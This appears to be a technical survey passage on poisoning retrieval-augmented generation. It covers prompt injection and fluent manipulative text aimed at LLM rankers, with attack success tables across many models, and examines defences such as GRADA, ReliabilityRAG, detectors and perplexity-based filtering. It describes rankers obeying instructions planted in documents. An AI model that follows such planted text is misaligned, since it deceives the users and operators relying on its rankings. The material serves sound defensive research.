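
Suppose the retriever returns four documents for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?". Document A is a company history that mentions Sam Altman, B is the poisoned passage naming Tim Cook, C describes OpenAI's products and D is about apple orchards.

In *pointwise* ranking, the operator gives the model the question and one document at a time, asks whether the document is relevant, and uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the document's score. Document A might score 0.90, B 0.85, C 0.30 and D 0.01. MonoT5, from the previous section, works similarly. The operator needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

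In *pairwise* ranking, the model sees two documents and picks the more relevant one. Comparing every pair among 50 documents takes 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 requests, or twice that if the operator shows each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the document listed first.

In *listwise* ranking, the model receives all four documents and outputs a ranking, such as "A, B, C, D". One request may be enough, but some models fail to produce a valid list.

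In *setwise* ranking, the model receives a small group of documents and outputs only the label of the best one, such as "A". A sorting algorithm then picks more groups until it has found the top ten, which takes far fewer requests than comparing every pair.

### What a large model might notice

A model that learned during training that Sam Altman runs OpenAI could use that fact to judge document B unreliable. Except in pointwise ranking, it also processes documents together, so it could detect that A and B contradict each other. An operator can also instruct it to rank misleading text lower, an instruction that a cross-encoder can't follow.

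Operators often use RAG for recent events and private files, where the model's own knowledge is most limited. The usual ranking prompts also cover only relevance, and a model may recognise manipulation without taking it into account.

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, provide evidence of this. They tested 15 ways of editing a description, usually of a product, to move it up a ranking. They used 729 items, four language models as listwise rankers and one cross-encoder, and measured how much of the possible climb each edit achieved:

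gain = (rank before − rank after) / (length of list − 1)

Nimase and colleagues found that adding quotations to a description moved it up about 1.3 places in a list of ten (a gain of 0.143) when Qwen2.5-14B did the ranking. On the cross-encoder, the same edits moved items down by almost a place. Qwen2.5-14B promoted the edited descriptions even though it could distinguish them from the originals almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98) when asked directly whether each description contained text meant to influence a ranking. The researchers did not check whether the added quotations were genuine.

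### Instructions inside the documents

The operator's request and the documents reach the ranker as one continuous text. Labels such as "Passage A" show where a document begins, but the model has no reliable way to tell the operator's instructions from those an attacker puts in a passage. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes two resulting failures. In *boundary confusion*, the model fails to separate a document's content from instructions planted in it. In *priority confusion*, it abandons the operator's criteria when the planted instructions conflict with them.

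The planted instructions either gave the ranker a new task, so that it stopped judging relevance, or kept the task but redefined relevance to favour the attacker's document. Neither kind required access to the ranker's parameters.

Yin, Wang and colleagues repeated these experiments in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (February 2026) and extended them to 14 models, including Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 models with 1 to 27 billion, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and two Flan-T5 models. They ran 4,096 ranking instances for each combination of model, ranking method, type of instruction and dataset. Each instance had a question and two documents for pairwise ranking, or four for setwise and listwise. The model first ranked the documents without an attack. The researchers then planted an instruction in a document that the model had not ranked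 first, and counted the attack as a success if the model then ranked that document first. They left out pointwise ranking because the attacks target comparisons between documents.

The table shows success rates on TREC-DL 2019, a standard test of web search, with the instruction at the end of the document.

| Model | Pairwise, new task | Pairwise, new criterion | Setwise, new task | Setwise, new criterion | Listwise, new criterion |
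|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 3% | 73% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 8% | 87% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 95% | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99% | 71% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4% | 3% | 6% | 5% | no valid output |

The choice of ranking method made a large difference for the two smallest Qwen models in the table but almost none for Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini.

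The pairwise and setwise rates differed from the original study's by less than six percentage points on average. Listwise results varied more, mainly because the original new-task instruction contained an error that led to invalid output. Yin and colleagues corrected the error after consulting the original team. They left that condition out of their later analyses, and the table omits it too.

Qian and colleagues concluded in *The Ranking Blind Spot* that the position of the instruction doesn't matter, but Yin and colleagues found that it often does. For Qwen3-32B with pairwise ranking and a new criterion, moving the instruction from the end of the document to the start cut the success rate from 95% to 58%. The figures in *The Ranking Blind Spot* show almost the same drop for this model, so the original conclusion was too strong.

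### Larger models and an older design

Both teams found that larger models were generally more vulnerable. This is probably because they follow instructions better, including ones they should ignore. The pattern was fairly consistent for Gemma-3 but irregular for Qwen3. Pairwise new-criterion attacks succeeded 75% of the time against the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, but only 3% of the time against the 1.7-billion model.

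In one small test by Qian and colleagues, however, the attack affected the larger model less. They took the top ten Google results for each of ten searches and planted an instruction in the page the model had ranked last. Averaged over the 11 ranking prompts they tried, the page's position shifted by 3.5 places with Llama-3-8B and 1.5 with Llama-3-70B. Whole web pages are much longer than the passages in the main tests, and Yin and colleagues found that attacks tended to work less well in longer documents. That might explain why the attack was weaker here, but not why it affected the larger model less.

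Google's Flan-T5 models, released in 2022, were the clearest exception. Across the pairwise and setwise tests, attacks succeeded against the two Flan-T5 models about 3% of the time, compared with 70% for Qwen3-0.6B under the same conditions. Flan-T5 models have an encoder that reads the whole input and a decoder that writes the answer. In the encoder, each token can draw on the tokens before and after it, whereas most current language models are decoder-only, so each token can draw only on earlier ones.

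Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions makes a model less likely to give too much weight to an instruction at the end. They also suggest that training Flan-T5 to fill in missing stretches of text taught it to notice passages that don't fit, but they tested neither explanation. Flan-T5's listwise scores of zero are not evidence of resistance, because it failed to produce valid listwise rankings even without an attack. An encoder-decoder design alone evidently doesn't make a ranker safe, since MonoT5 has one too, and Nimase and colleagues cite earlier work in which planted text inflated its relevance scores.

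### How far ranking quality falls

A success rate shows how often an attacker can change one choice. To measure the effect on a whole ranking, Yin and colleagues used nDCG@10, which adds up the relevance grades of the first ten documents, gives lower positions less weight and divides by the best possible total:

nDCG@10 = [Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)] / [the same sum for the ideal order]

Here gᵢ is the relevance grade of the document in position i. A perfect ranking scores 1.

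In one experiment, BM25 found candidates for each question, a setwise ranker re-ranked the top 100, and an instruction was planted in every candidate that human judges had marked as irrelevant. The average nDCG@10 over 15 models fell from 0.658 to 0.295. This average includes the two Flan-T5 models, whose scores did not fall, and Gemma-3-1B, which could barely rank even without the attack. For the other twelve, the average fell by about two thirds, from 0.691 to 0.235. BM25 alone scored 0.506, and these twelve models did worse than that in 47 of 48 attacked conditions.

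Yin and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker is unrealistic, since they would have to know which candidates were irrelevant and be able to edit all of them. A high success rate also does not always mean a large loss in ranking quality. Attacks succeeded more often on DBpedia, a collection of short entries about people, places and things, than on TREC-DL 2019, but ranking quality fell much further on TREC-DL.

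For a RAG system, though, a small loss can hide a serious attack. Suppose all ten documents in a ranking are equally relevant, and an attacker pushes an irrelevant, poisoned document into first place, moving the others down and the last one out. The nDCG@10 falls only from 1 to 0.78, but the generator receives the poisoned document, and CorruptRAG needed only one such document to change most answers.

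### Fluent text that wins a higher place

An attacker can also raise a document's rank without giving the ranker any instructions. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate short additions to product descriptions, choosing words for their effect on the ranking and how natural they sounded. Each list contained ten products in random order, so a product's average rank without an attack should be about 5.5. On four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the additions improved the average rank to between 2.4 and 5.3.

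Earlier methods of this kind often produced garbled text. For books ranked by Llama-3.1-8B, the new additions had a perplexity of 16, against 76 and 92 for two older methods. One addition included an unsupported claim that a book had won a Pulitzer Prize, and the book ranked first. The claim was fluent but false, and a model with broad general knowledge should have had some chance of detecting it.

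The same kind of text had no clear effect on GPT-5.1, a much larger model. When Xing and colleagues tuned additions on Llama-3.1-8B and tried them on GPT-5.1, the average rank was 5.76, slightly worse than chance. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, is the newest commercial model in any of these ranking studies, and none of them tested a frontier model released in 2026. The result doesn't show how GPT-5.1 would respond to planted instructions or to text tuned using its own rankings.

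Nimase and colleagues tested optimised text only with a ranking prompt that the attacker hadn't seen, and it did poorly. Text added using Xing and colleagues' method gained only 0.026, even on the model used to tune it. Ordinary rewriting by a language model without access to the ranker did better, with gains of 0.079 to 0.125 for the six strongest styles. The most effective attack used the ranker's responses to improve its text. It gained 0.179, or about 1.6 places in a list of ten, and moved 24% of items into first place. In these tests, access to the ranker's output was therefore more useful to an attacker than access to its parameters, though Nimase and colleagues note that optimised text might do as well if the attacker could tune it on the operator's actual prompt.

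Reported gains also depend heavily on the test set-up. The same texts from an older attack scored 0.25 with its developers' evaluation script and 0.05 with the shared script in *GEO-Bench*.

### Protection or a second target

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a shopping assistant on Amazon product data to see how a ranker affects a whole system. A retriever found ten products, Qwen3-8B re-ranked them as a list, and another copy of the model recommended three.

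They first kept the ten retrieved products fixed and compared the system with and without the re-ranker. Averaged over seven attacks, re-ranking raised the share of attacked products that the assistant recommended by 16.5 percentage points. Passing on only the top five products instead of all ten lowered that share by 4.6 points, leaving a net increase of 11.9 points.

They then ran the full system, including the retriever, and attacked products that the re-ranker had originally placed tenth. Only the top five reached the generator, so none of these products would have done so without an attack. The table averages the results over BM25 and a dense retriever.

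| Attack | Reached the re-ranker | Reached the generator | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 59% | 21% | 15% |
| Optimised token strings (average of three) | 75% | 4% | 1% |
| Text refined by a language model, search method | 88% | 43% | 40% |
| Text refined by a language model, written as a review | 92% | 61% | 47% |
| Text refined by a language model, written as reasoning | 95% | 68% | 54% |

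The re-ranker helped against optimised strings. Three quarters of them got past the retriever, but few reached the top five, because the attacker had tuned them to influence the final recommendation, not the ranking. A cross-encoder offers the same kind of protection.

The retriever provided most of the protection against fixed instructions. When the set of retrieved products was held constant, these instructions moved a product from tenth place to about fourth on average. In the full system, they often made the product's description match the search less well, so about 40% of the products never reached the re-ranker. An attacker might avoid this by adding a short string tuned for retrieval, as Chang and colleagues did in their attack, but Yin and colleagues did not test that combination.

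Text refined by a language model kept the product description relevant to the search and worked on both the ranker and the generator. The ranker gave little protection against such text. It ranked 43% to 68% of these products in the top five, although it had put all of them last before the attack.

These experiments concern products, and none measured how a language-model ranker treats a false answer to a factual question. The closest evidence is still PoisonedRAG, whose attack succeeded on most questions even when a separate model graded each document's relevance. An operator therefore has reason to expect a language-model ranker to help against text tuned to a different model, but not against relevant text written to influence rankers.

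### Defences for the ranker

Qian and colleagues proposed separate channels for trusted instructions, training on examples of attacks, and detectors for manipulative text, but tested none of them. Later studies have mostly tested detectors.

In their shopping experiment, Yin and colleagues tried three ready-made detectors. The best, Meta's Prompt Guard, caught over 90% of fixed instructions but almost none of the text refined by a language model. After they trained it further on attacked and clean documents from 104 searches, it caught most examples of every attack. Its published scores imply a false-positive rate of roughly 3% to 5%. When one document in ten was poisoned, 29% of the documents it flagged were clean. If one in a thousand were poisoned, it would flag roughly 30 to 50 clean documents for each poisoned one. The researchers separated training and test data by search, so the detector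 had probably seen every type of attack in training.

*GEO-Bench* also shows that a detector with a good AUROC can miss many manipulated texts. With the threshold set to flag 6% of original descriptions, the Qwen detector caught every example from two of the three optimised-string attacks. It caught only 22% to 60% of texts improved using the ranker's responses, depending on which model wrote them, and 10% of rewrites in an authoritative tone.

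*SCI-Defense* (2026) reports better results for a detector aimed at persuasive text. With the detector in place, the targeted products reached the top three in 6.0% of 2,400 attacks, close to their 7.1% rate without any attack. In a separate test, the detector wrongly flagged one of 429 clean texts.

An adaptive attacker could still undo these gains. No attacker in *GEO-Bench* had access to the detector. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that defences for agents with reported attack success rates near zero on fixed tests have collapsed once attackers could optimise against them.

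Choosing a different ranker may work better than adding a detector. In the February study, Flan-T5-XL's ranking quality stayed between 0.69 and 0.71 under every attack, while Qwen3-14B, the best model when not attacked, fell from 0.75 to at most 0.25. An operator who can use pairwise or setwise ranking would lose about 0.05 in normal use by choosing Flan-T5-XL, but gain much greater resistance to the instructions used in these attacks. However, Qian and colleagues had developed those instructions on decoder-only models, and nobody in the study tried to write instructions that would work on Flan-T5.

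## Ranking documents by how well they agree with one another

To be retrieved, a poisoned document has to resemble the question, but it doesn't have to resemble the other retrieved documents. Two systems try to exploit this. *GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar the retrieved documents are to one another, and *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) checks whether they lead to contradictory answers. Both systems depend on honest documents agreeing with one another and outnumbering the poisoned ones.

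### GRADA's similarity graph

GRADA retrieves more documents than the generator will read, usually ten instead of five. It treats them as points in a graph and joins each pair with an edge. In the simplest version, the weight of an edge is the similarity of the two documents, measured by either the cosine similarity of their embeddings or a BM25 score. The BM25 score depends on which document serves as the query, so GRADA computes it both ways and averages the two scores.

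A stronger version subtracts a penalty if the documents resemble the question *q*:

wᵢⱼ = max(sim(i, j) − α × [sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)], 0)

Zheng and colleagues set α to 0.4. The penalty targets documents that copy the question, as PoisonedRAG's do.

Each of the N documents starts with a score of 1/N. GRADA then updates the scores with a formula based on PageRank, which Google originally used to rank web pages by their links:

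sᵢ(new) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ / Wⱼ) × sⱼ(old)

Wⱼ is the total weight of document j's edges, and d is usually 0.85. In each round, every document passes 85% of its score to its neighbours, with more going along heavier edges, and receives a small fixed amount. GRADA repeats this until the scores settle, then gives the top five documents to the generator.

### Four honest documents and one poisoned one

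Suppose the retriever returns four clean documents about OpenAI's leadership and one poisoned document naming Tim Cook. The clean documents have a similarity of 0.8 to one another and 0.3 to the poisoned one. These invented numbers are close to the averages Zheng and colleagues report (0.82 and 0.35). The penalty is switched off for now.

Each honest document's edges add up to 3 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.7, and the poisoned document's to 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. All five start at 0.2. After one round, the scores are:

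poisoned: 0.03 + 0.85 × 4 × (0.3/2.7) × 0.2 = 0.106

honest: 0.03 + 0.85 × [3 × (0.8/2.7) × 0.2 + (0.3/1.2) × 0.2] = 0.224

They settle at 0.114 for the poisoned document and 0.222 for each honest one, so the poisoned document ranks last.

Now suppose four documents are poisoned and one is honest, with the same similarities. Only the labels in the calculation change, so each poisoned document scores 0.222 and the honest one 0.114. Even with three poisoned documents and two honest ones, the poisoned ones score higher, at 0.216 each against 0.175, so a system that keeps the top three would keep only poisoned documents.

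The penalty helps a great deal against a single poisoned document. Suppose the honest documents have a similarity of 0.6 to the question and the poisoned one has 0.9. An edge between two honest documents then has a weight of 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.32. An edge between an honest document and the poisoned one has a weight of 0.3 − 0.4 × 1.5 = −0.3, which is set to zero. The poisoned document therefore loses all its edges and ends with a score of 0.03, compared with 0.2 for each honest document.

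A second poisoned document can undo this. If the two have a similarity of 0.8, the edge between them weighs only 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.08. But the formula divides each edge's weight by the document's total, and the poisoned documents have no other edges, so all the score that each one passes on goes to the other. Both end up with a score of 0.2, the same as the three unpoisoned documents.

### GRADA's results

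Zheng and colleagues tested four existing attacks on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, with Contriever as the retriever. They inserted one poisoned document per question instead of PoisonedRAG's usual five. The table gives results for GPT-3.5-Turbo and the version of GRADA with the penalty. Accuracy is the share of replies that exactly match the correct answer, measured without an attack.

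| Benchmark | PoisonedRAG success, undefended | With GRADA | Embedded instruction success, undefended | With GRADA | Accuracy, undefended | With GRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 55.7% | 3.0% | 98% | 2% | 58.6% | 62.0% |
| HotpotQA | 59.0% | 10.0% | 100% | 27% | 64.3% | 50.0% |
| MS MARCO | 46.5% | 8.5% | 88% | 1% | 76.0% | 75.3% |

On Natural Questions, a BGE cross-encoder lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate only from 55.7% to 46.5%. This relative fall of about a sixth is close to what Qian measured for SilentRetrieval and far smaller than what Nie and colleagues found when they combined re-ranking with chunking. GRADA was also fast, adding about 0.05 seconds per question.

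GRADA did worst on HotpotQA, where answering a question often requires facts from two documents. One question is whether two Manhattan towers are both used for real estate. Honest documents about two different buildings have less in common than several documents about one, so GRADA can discard a document the generator needs. The loss of accuracy also depends on the generator. With Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy without an attack fell from 60% to 32% on HotpotQA and from 67% to 55% on Natural Questions.

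The defence became less effective as the number of poisoned documents rose. When half of the ten retrieved documents were poisoned, the version with the penalty still reduced attack success by 27%, but it filtered out only 38% of the poisoned documents. The version that compared embeddings without a penalty did little better than no defence. Zheng and colleagues recommend retrieving at least twice as many documents as the generator needs, so that poisoned ones stay in the minority. This doesn't guarantee a clean majority, however, because an attacker can insert more poisoned documents.

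None of the four attacks was designed to evade GRADA. An adaptive attacker could exploit the fact that similar documents don't necessarily agree. For example, a sentence naming Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive has almost the same wording as one naming Tim Cook. SilentRetrieval's documents are edited copies of genuine passages, so they would probably have strong edges to genuine documents.

### ReliabilityRAG's contradiction graph

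ReliabilityRAG should be better at catching a lightly edited copy, because it compares answers. The generator first answers the question from each retrieved document separately, and the system discards any document that leads to "I don't know". A natural language inference (NLI) model, trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then compares every pair of answers. If the probability of contradiction is at least 0.5, ReliabilityRAG draws an edge between the two documents. An edge therefore means disagreement, not similarity as in GRADA.

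The system then looks for the largest group of documents with no edges between them, called a maximum independent set. With ten documents there are only 1,024 possible groups, so checking them all takes about a millisecond. The generator writes the final answer from the chosen group. With Mistral-7B, the median time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. Generating the separate answers takes most of the extra time.

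Suppose the documents ranked 1, 2 and 4 lead to the answer "Sam Altman" and those ranked 3 and 5 lead to "Tim Cook". The largest consistent group is {1, 2, 4}. If document 2 is irrelevant, {1, 4} and {3, 5} are the same size, and ReliabilityRAG picks {1, 4} because it contains the highest-ranked document. This version uses rank only to break ties, so it would choose three consistent poisoned documents at ranks 8, 9 and 10 over two unpoisoned ones at ranks 1 and 2.

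For larger sets of documents, Shen and colleagues sample in a way that gives more weight to rank. The system draws 20 samples of two documents each from a set of 50, with each document 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked above it. The top document has about a 10% chance in each draw, and the last has about 0.06%. The generator answers from each sample, and the system uses the contradiction graph to compare the 20 answers.

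### What the guarantee covers

Shen and colleagues give three proofs, each under different conditions, that no poisoned document ends up in the chosen group. The answer can still be wrong, because unpoisoned documents can contain errors and the generator can misread them.

| Case | Number of poisoned documents | Their rank | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model makes no mistakes | Fewer than half | Any | The chosen group is exactly the set of honest documents |
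| NLI model makes some mistakes | At most a fifth | Any | The chance of choosing a poisoned document falls exponentially as the number of documents grows |
| Sampling | No fixed number | Limited by their total weight in the draw | Poison stays out with high probability, given enough samples and a reliable way to combine the answers |

The second proof assumes that the NLI model's errors are independent, which is doubtful when one attacker writes several similar documents. It also requires the rate of false contradictions between honest documents to stay below 1/(2*m*), where *m* is the number of honest documents. That means under about 6% for eight honest documents and under 1.25% for forty. The result holds only for a sufficiently large set, so it gives no definite probability for ten documents. Shen and colleagues simulated smaller sets. With a false contradiction rate of 5% and 20% or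 40% of real contradictions missed, poisoned documents rarely entered the chosen group until there were more than about three among ten.

For sampling, suppose the NLI model is perfect and each sample contains two documents. More than half of the samples must be free of poison on average, so the poisoned documents' total weight η must satisfy (1 − η)² > 1/2, which puts η below about 29%. With the weights above, either the top three documents or all 38 from rank 13 down could be poisoned without exceeding this limit. When η is that close to the limit, twenty samples give almost no assurance. When η is 10%, about the weight of the top document, the proof shows that the chance of failure is at most 2.1%.

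In practice, a poisoned document at rank 1 of 50 entered the chosen group for 61.4% of questions. The difference is so large because the proofs assume that every honest document is relevant and, in the 2.1% example, that contradiction detection is perfect. Shen and colleagues found that only 26% of the search results for RealtimeQA questions, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA contained the correct answer word for word. If three out of ten documents support the right answer and one is poisoned, the other six may drop out as irrelevant, which leaves the poisoned document as one of four and exceeds the limit of a fifth.

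The proofs also assume that a document has the same effect alone as alongside others. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might write a document that seems harmless alone and misleads the generator only when combined with others.

### ReliabilityRAG under attack

Shen and colleagues tested the system on 100 news questions from RealtimeQA, 500 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and 50 requests for biographies. The documents were Google search results that a second model had re-ranked. In the main tests, the attacker replaced one document with a false statement or an embedded instruction. The table shows accuracy for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents.

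| Benchmark and system | No attack | Instruction at rank 1 | Instruction at rank 10 | False statement at rank 1 | False statement at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, undefended | 77% | 49% | 64% | 45% | 55% |
| RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| Natural Questions, undefended | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 58.6% | 63.6% |
| Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% |

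ReliabilityRAG barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack, and it recovered most of the accuracy lost to attacks. It also worked on biographies, where RobustRAG, an earlier defence that combines keywords from separate answers, lost much of the detail.

When Shen and colleagues tested the sampling version with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, embedded instructions succeeded about 22% of the time at rank 1 but only 1% at rank 50. RobustRAG did better at rank 1 because it doesn't place extra trust in highly ranked documents. Sampling by rank is therefore a good choice only if attackers struggle to reach the top of the results. Web search providers have spent decades fighting such manipulation, but a dense retriever searching a company's files has no comparable protection.

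Shen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on the sampling version. The attacker's document led to an answer that included both the correct and the false claim, which the NLI model rarely flagged as a contradiction. At rank 1, the document entered the chosen group for 72.4% of questions, up from 61.4%, but accuracy rose slightly, from 55.2% to 57.8%, because the generator often picked the correct claim. This was a single attack on one model and one benchmark, and Shen and colleagues call for tests of more sophisticated attacks.

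In another test, with the four lowest-ranked of ten documents poisoned, ReliabilityRAG's accuracy on RealtimeQA was about 52%, twice RobustRAG's 26%. However, every document that lacked the correct answer had been replaced with a rephrased copy of one that contained it. The honest documents were therefore certain to agree, which made the test much easier than one with ordinary search results.

### When poisoned documents agree

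Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, tested the opposite case, in which the poisoned documents agree. For each question, they wrote three differently worded passages supporting the same false answer and added them to the candidates from which Contriever chose five. On Natural Questions, at least one passage reached the top five for 94.1% of questions, and all three did for 52.9%. The generator was Qwen2.5-7B.

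Among questions where at least one poisoned passage reached the top five, the attack succeeded 57.6% of the time without a defence and 51.2% with ReliabilityRAG. The success rate with ReliabilityRAG was 22.8% when one poisoned passage was in the top five, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. Two can be enough for the attack to succeed because the other three passages may be irrelevant or lead to different answers, leaving the pair as the largest consistent group.

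These figures may make ReliabilityRAG look worse than it is. Li and colleagues were proposing a rival defence, and their version of ReliabilityRAG treated any two short answers that didn't match as a contradiction, which turned the method into a vote for the most common answer. Accuracy without an attack fell from 32.8% to 21.6%, whereas Shen and colleagues had found almost no loss. Adding the passages directly to the list of candidates also helped the attacker. When the passages had to be retrieved from the full collection, all three reached the top five for only 19.9% of questions. In that setting, ReliabilityRAG reduced attack success from 51.3% to 41.7%.

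GRADA did better, with an attack success rate of 24.5% in a smaller test. This may be because it normally chooses five documents from ten, and three poisoned documents among ten are still a minority. When Li and colleagues gave extra weight to relevance, the rate rose to 35.2%. The original GRADA subtracts relevance instead, so these figures don't show how its penalty would perform against coordinated passages.

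An agreement check can fail along with the re-ranker it supplements, because both rely on the same retrieved evidence. The layered system in *TriShieldRAG* (2026) cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 79% to 1%, but under an adaptive attack, poisoned documents misled both the re-ranker and the agreement check. Some filters instead treat strong agreement as suspicious, although *GuardRAG* (2026) acknowledges that closely related legitimate documents can look like coordinated poisoning.

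### When honest documents are few or disagree

For an obscure question, such as which journalists are best at eating hot dogs, there may be no honest majority. Given ten search results for that question, ReliabilityRAG would probably discard nine as irrelevant and keep the BBC reporter's invented ranking, because nothing contradicted it. GRADA might rank his page low if the other nine resembled one another, but it would do the same to an honest page that was the only one to answer an obscure question. Zhang and colleagues checked Natural Questions and found that even ordinary questions can have few good sources.

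Honest sources can also contradict each other. Historians may give different dates for the same event, and a question such as "What is the population of London?" has several correct answers depending on the boundary and the year. Shen and colleagues say that their system would then favour the view in the highest-ranked documents. According to their algorithm, this happens only when the competing groups are the same size. Otherwise the system favours the larger group, whatever its rank. They suggest that a future version could detect several strong groups and either present each view or ask the user what they meant.

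Recent corrections are a more serious problem. Suppose a company appointed a new chief executive this morning. One retrieved page names her, and six older pages name her predecessor. All seven were accurate when written, but ReliabilityRAG would find six contradictions and discard the only page that is still correct. GRADA would be more likely to keep the new page because it shares most of its subject matter and wording with the old ones, but it would be likely to keep a forged announcement for the same reason. Shen and colleagues suggest that company systems could use a document's last-updated date or its author's seniority as a sign of reliability. Dates would help genuine corrections, but a newly inserted poisoned document would also have a recent date.

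## Filtering documents by unusual text or unusual attention

GRADA and ReliabilityRAG can fail when poisoned documents outnumber the useful unpoisoned ones. Other filters don't rely on a majority among the documents. Some look for wording to which a language model assigns low probability, while others monitor the generator's internal values as it processes the documents and answers.

### Perplexity

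A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one score for a text of *n* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The table uses invented probabilities and treats each word as one token.

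| Text | Probability of each token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "Sam Altman runs OpenAI" | 1/10, 1/2, 1/5, 1/4 | 4.5 |
| "Tim Cook runs OpenAI" | 1/10, 1/2, 1/5, 1/20 | 6.7 |
| Four unrelated word fragments | 1/10, 1/1,000, 1/10,000, 1/1,000 | 562 |

The search that produces an optimised token string chooses tokens for their effect on the embedding, so most of them are improbable in context. GPT-2 could therefore separate the strings of Zhong and colleagues from Wikipedia text almost perfectly. A false sentence, however, has ordinary grammar and vocabulary, and at most a few of its words are surprising. In a passage of 130 tokens, making one token five times less probable raises the perplexity by only about 1%.

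Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *ADMIT* that poisoned passages can even have lower perplexity than honest ones. Their attack targets fact-checking systems, which retrieve passages about a claim and label it as supported or refuted. A language model writes short passages in the style of news reports and official statements, without access to the retriever or the generator. When the system retrieved ten passages, five of them honest, the attack still reversed 65% to 80% of the verdicts, depending on the type of model.

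To test perplexity as a filter, Wu and colleagues mixed one poisoned passage with the nine most relevant clean passages for each of 100 claims per dataset. The AUROC was 0.23, so the filter usually rated clean passages as more suspicious than poisoned ones. At one threshold, it removed over 60% of the clean passages and kept more than 80% of the poisoned ones.

The likely reason is that language models tend to produce common phrasing, whereas honest passages contain names, measurements and technical terms that are hard to predict. Wu and colleagues name the software that split the text into tokens but not the model that supplied the probabilities, so the exact figure is difficult to check. An operator could reverse the filter and remove the most predictable text, which would have given an AUROC of 0.77 on these passages. But an attacker could evade the reversed filter with slightly clumsier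 writing, and it would penalise well-edited honest documents.

Two other detectors also failed. FakeWatch, a classifier trained on real and fake news, labelled nearly all the poisoned passages as real. A measure of word overlap, meant to find passages that differed from the rest, failed because poisoned passages shared at least as many words with one another as clean passages did.

### RAGuard: comparing two halves of a document

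An average over a whole document can hide a short stretch of gibberish. RAGuard, which Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, therefore scores each half separately. It works as follows:

1. The system retrieves 15 documents instead of five, to bring in more honest ones.
2. It splits each document into two, either near the middle or at a punctuation mark. GPT-2 gives each half a score *f*, which is the logarithm of its perplexity.
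3. It removes documents with an unusually large difference between the halves, f(first) − f(second), in either direction.
4. It removes documents in which the higher of the two scores is unusually high.
5. It removes documents that are unusually similar to the question, and passes the five highest-ranked survivors to the generator.

RAGuard sets its cut-offs by scoring 1,000 random documents from the collection. The difference test removes documents that score in the lowest or highest 2.5% of that range, and the other two tests remove only those in the highest 2.5%. The difference test alone should therefore remove about 5% of ordinary documents, and all three tests together up to 10%.

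Suppose a document starts with an optimised string and ends with a false statement, and its halves score 7 and 3.5. The whole document then scores 5.25, which is a perplexity of 190. A legitimate document full of technical terms might score that high too. But if the halves of nearly all legitimate documents differ by less than 1, a difference of 3.5 is enough to identify the poisoned one. An attacker could remove the difference by filling both halves with gibberish, but the document would then fail the next test.

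The similarity test targets fluent documents that copy the question. As the paper describes it, this test would remove every retrieved passage, because the 15 best matches among the 2.7 million passages in Natural Questions are all more similar to the question than nearly every randomly chosen passage. But Cheng and colleagues report a false-positive rate of only 4.7% for this test alone on Natural Questions, so they must have set the threshold another way.

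The RAGuard evaluation used 100 questions per benchmark, with Contriever as the retriever and GPT-3.5 as the generator. The attacker had white-box access to the retriever and inserted five documents per question. The table shows the results for PoisonedRAG.

| Benchmark | Miss rate, whole-document perplexity | False-positive rate, whole-document perplexity | Miss rate, RAGuard | False-positive rate, RAGuard |
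|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 40.7% | 69.7% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| HotpotQA | 58.7% | 70.4% | 5.9% | 9.9% |
| MS MARCO | 41.6% | 39.6% | 7.6% | 3.9% |

On Natural Questions, the whole-document filter removed 59% of the poisoned documents and 70% of the legitimate ones, so deleting documents at random would have worked better. RAGuard caught about 92% of embedded instructions on each benchmark. With RAGuard, the system answered 97% to 100% of the questions correctly under the PoisonedRAG attack. But accuracy began to fall when the attacker inserted more than seven documents per question, because most questions had no more than five relevant legitimate documents.

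Some of the figures reported for RAGuard contradict each other. RAGuard removes a document that fails any of its tests, so adding a test can't reduce false positives. Yet on Natural Questions, the difference and similarity tests together had a false-positive rate of 40.0%, compared with 2.8% for all three tests. On MS MARCO, the two perplexity tests caught 65% of the poisoned documents and the similarity test caught 20%, so all three could catch at most 85%, but the reported figure is 92%. These results can't all come from the same documents and thresholds, so the headline rates are less certain than they look.

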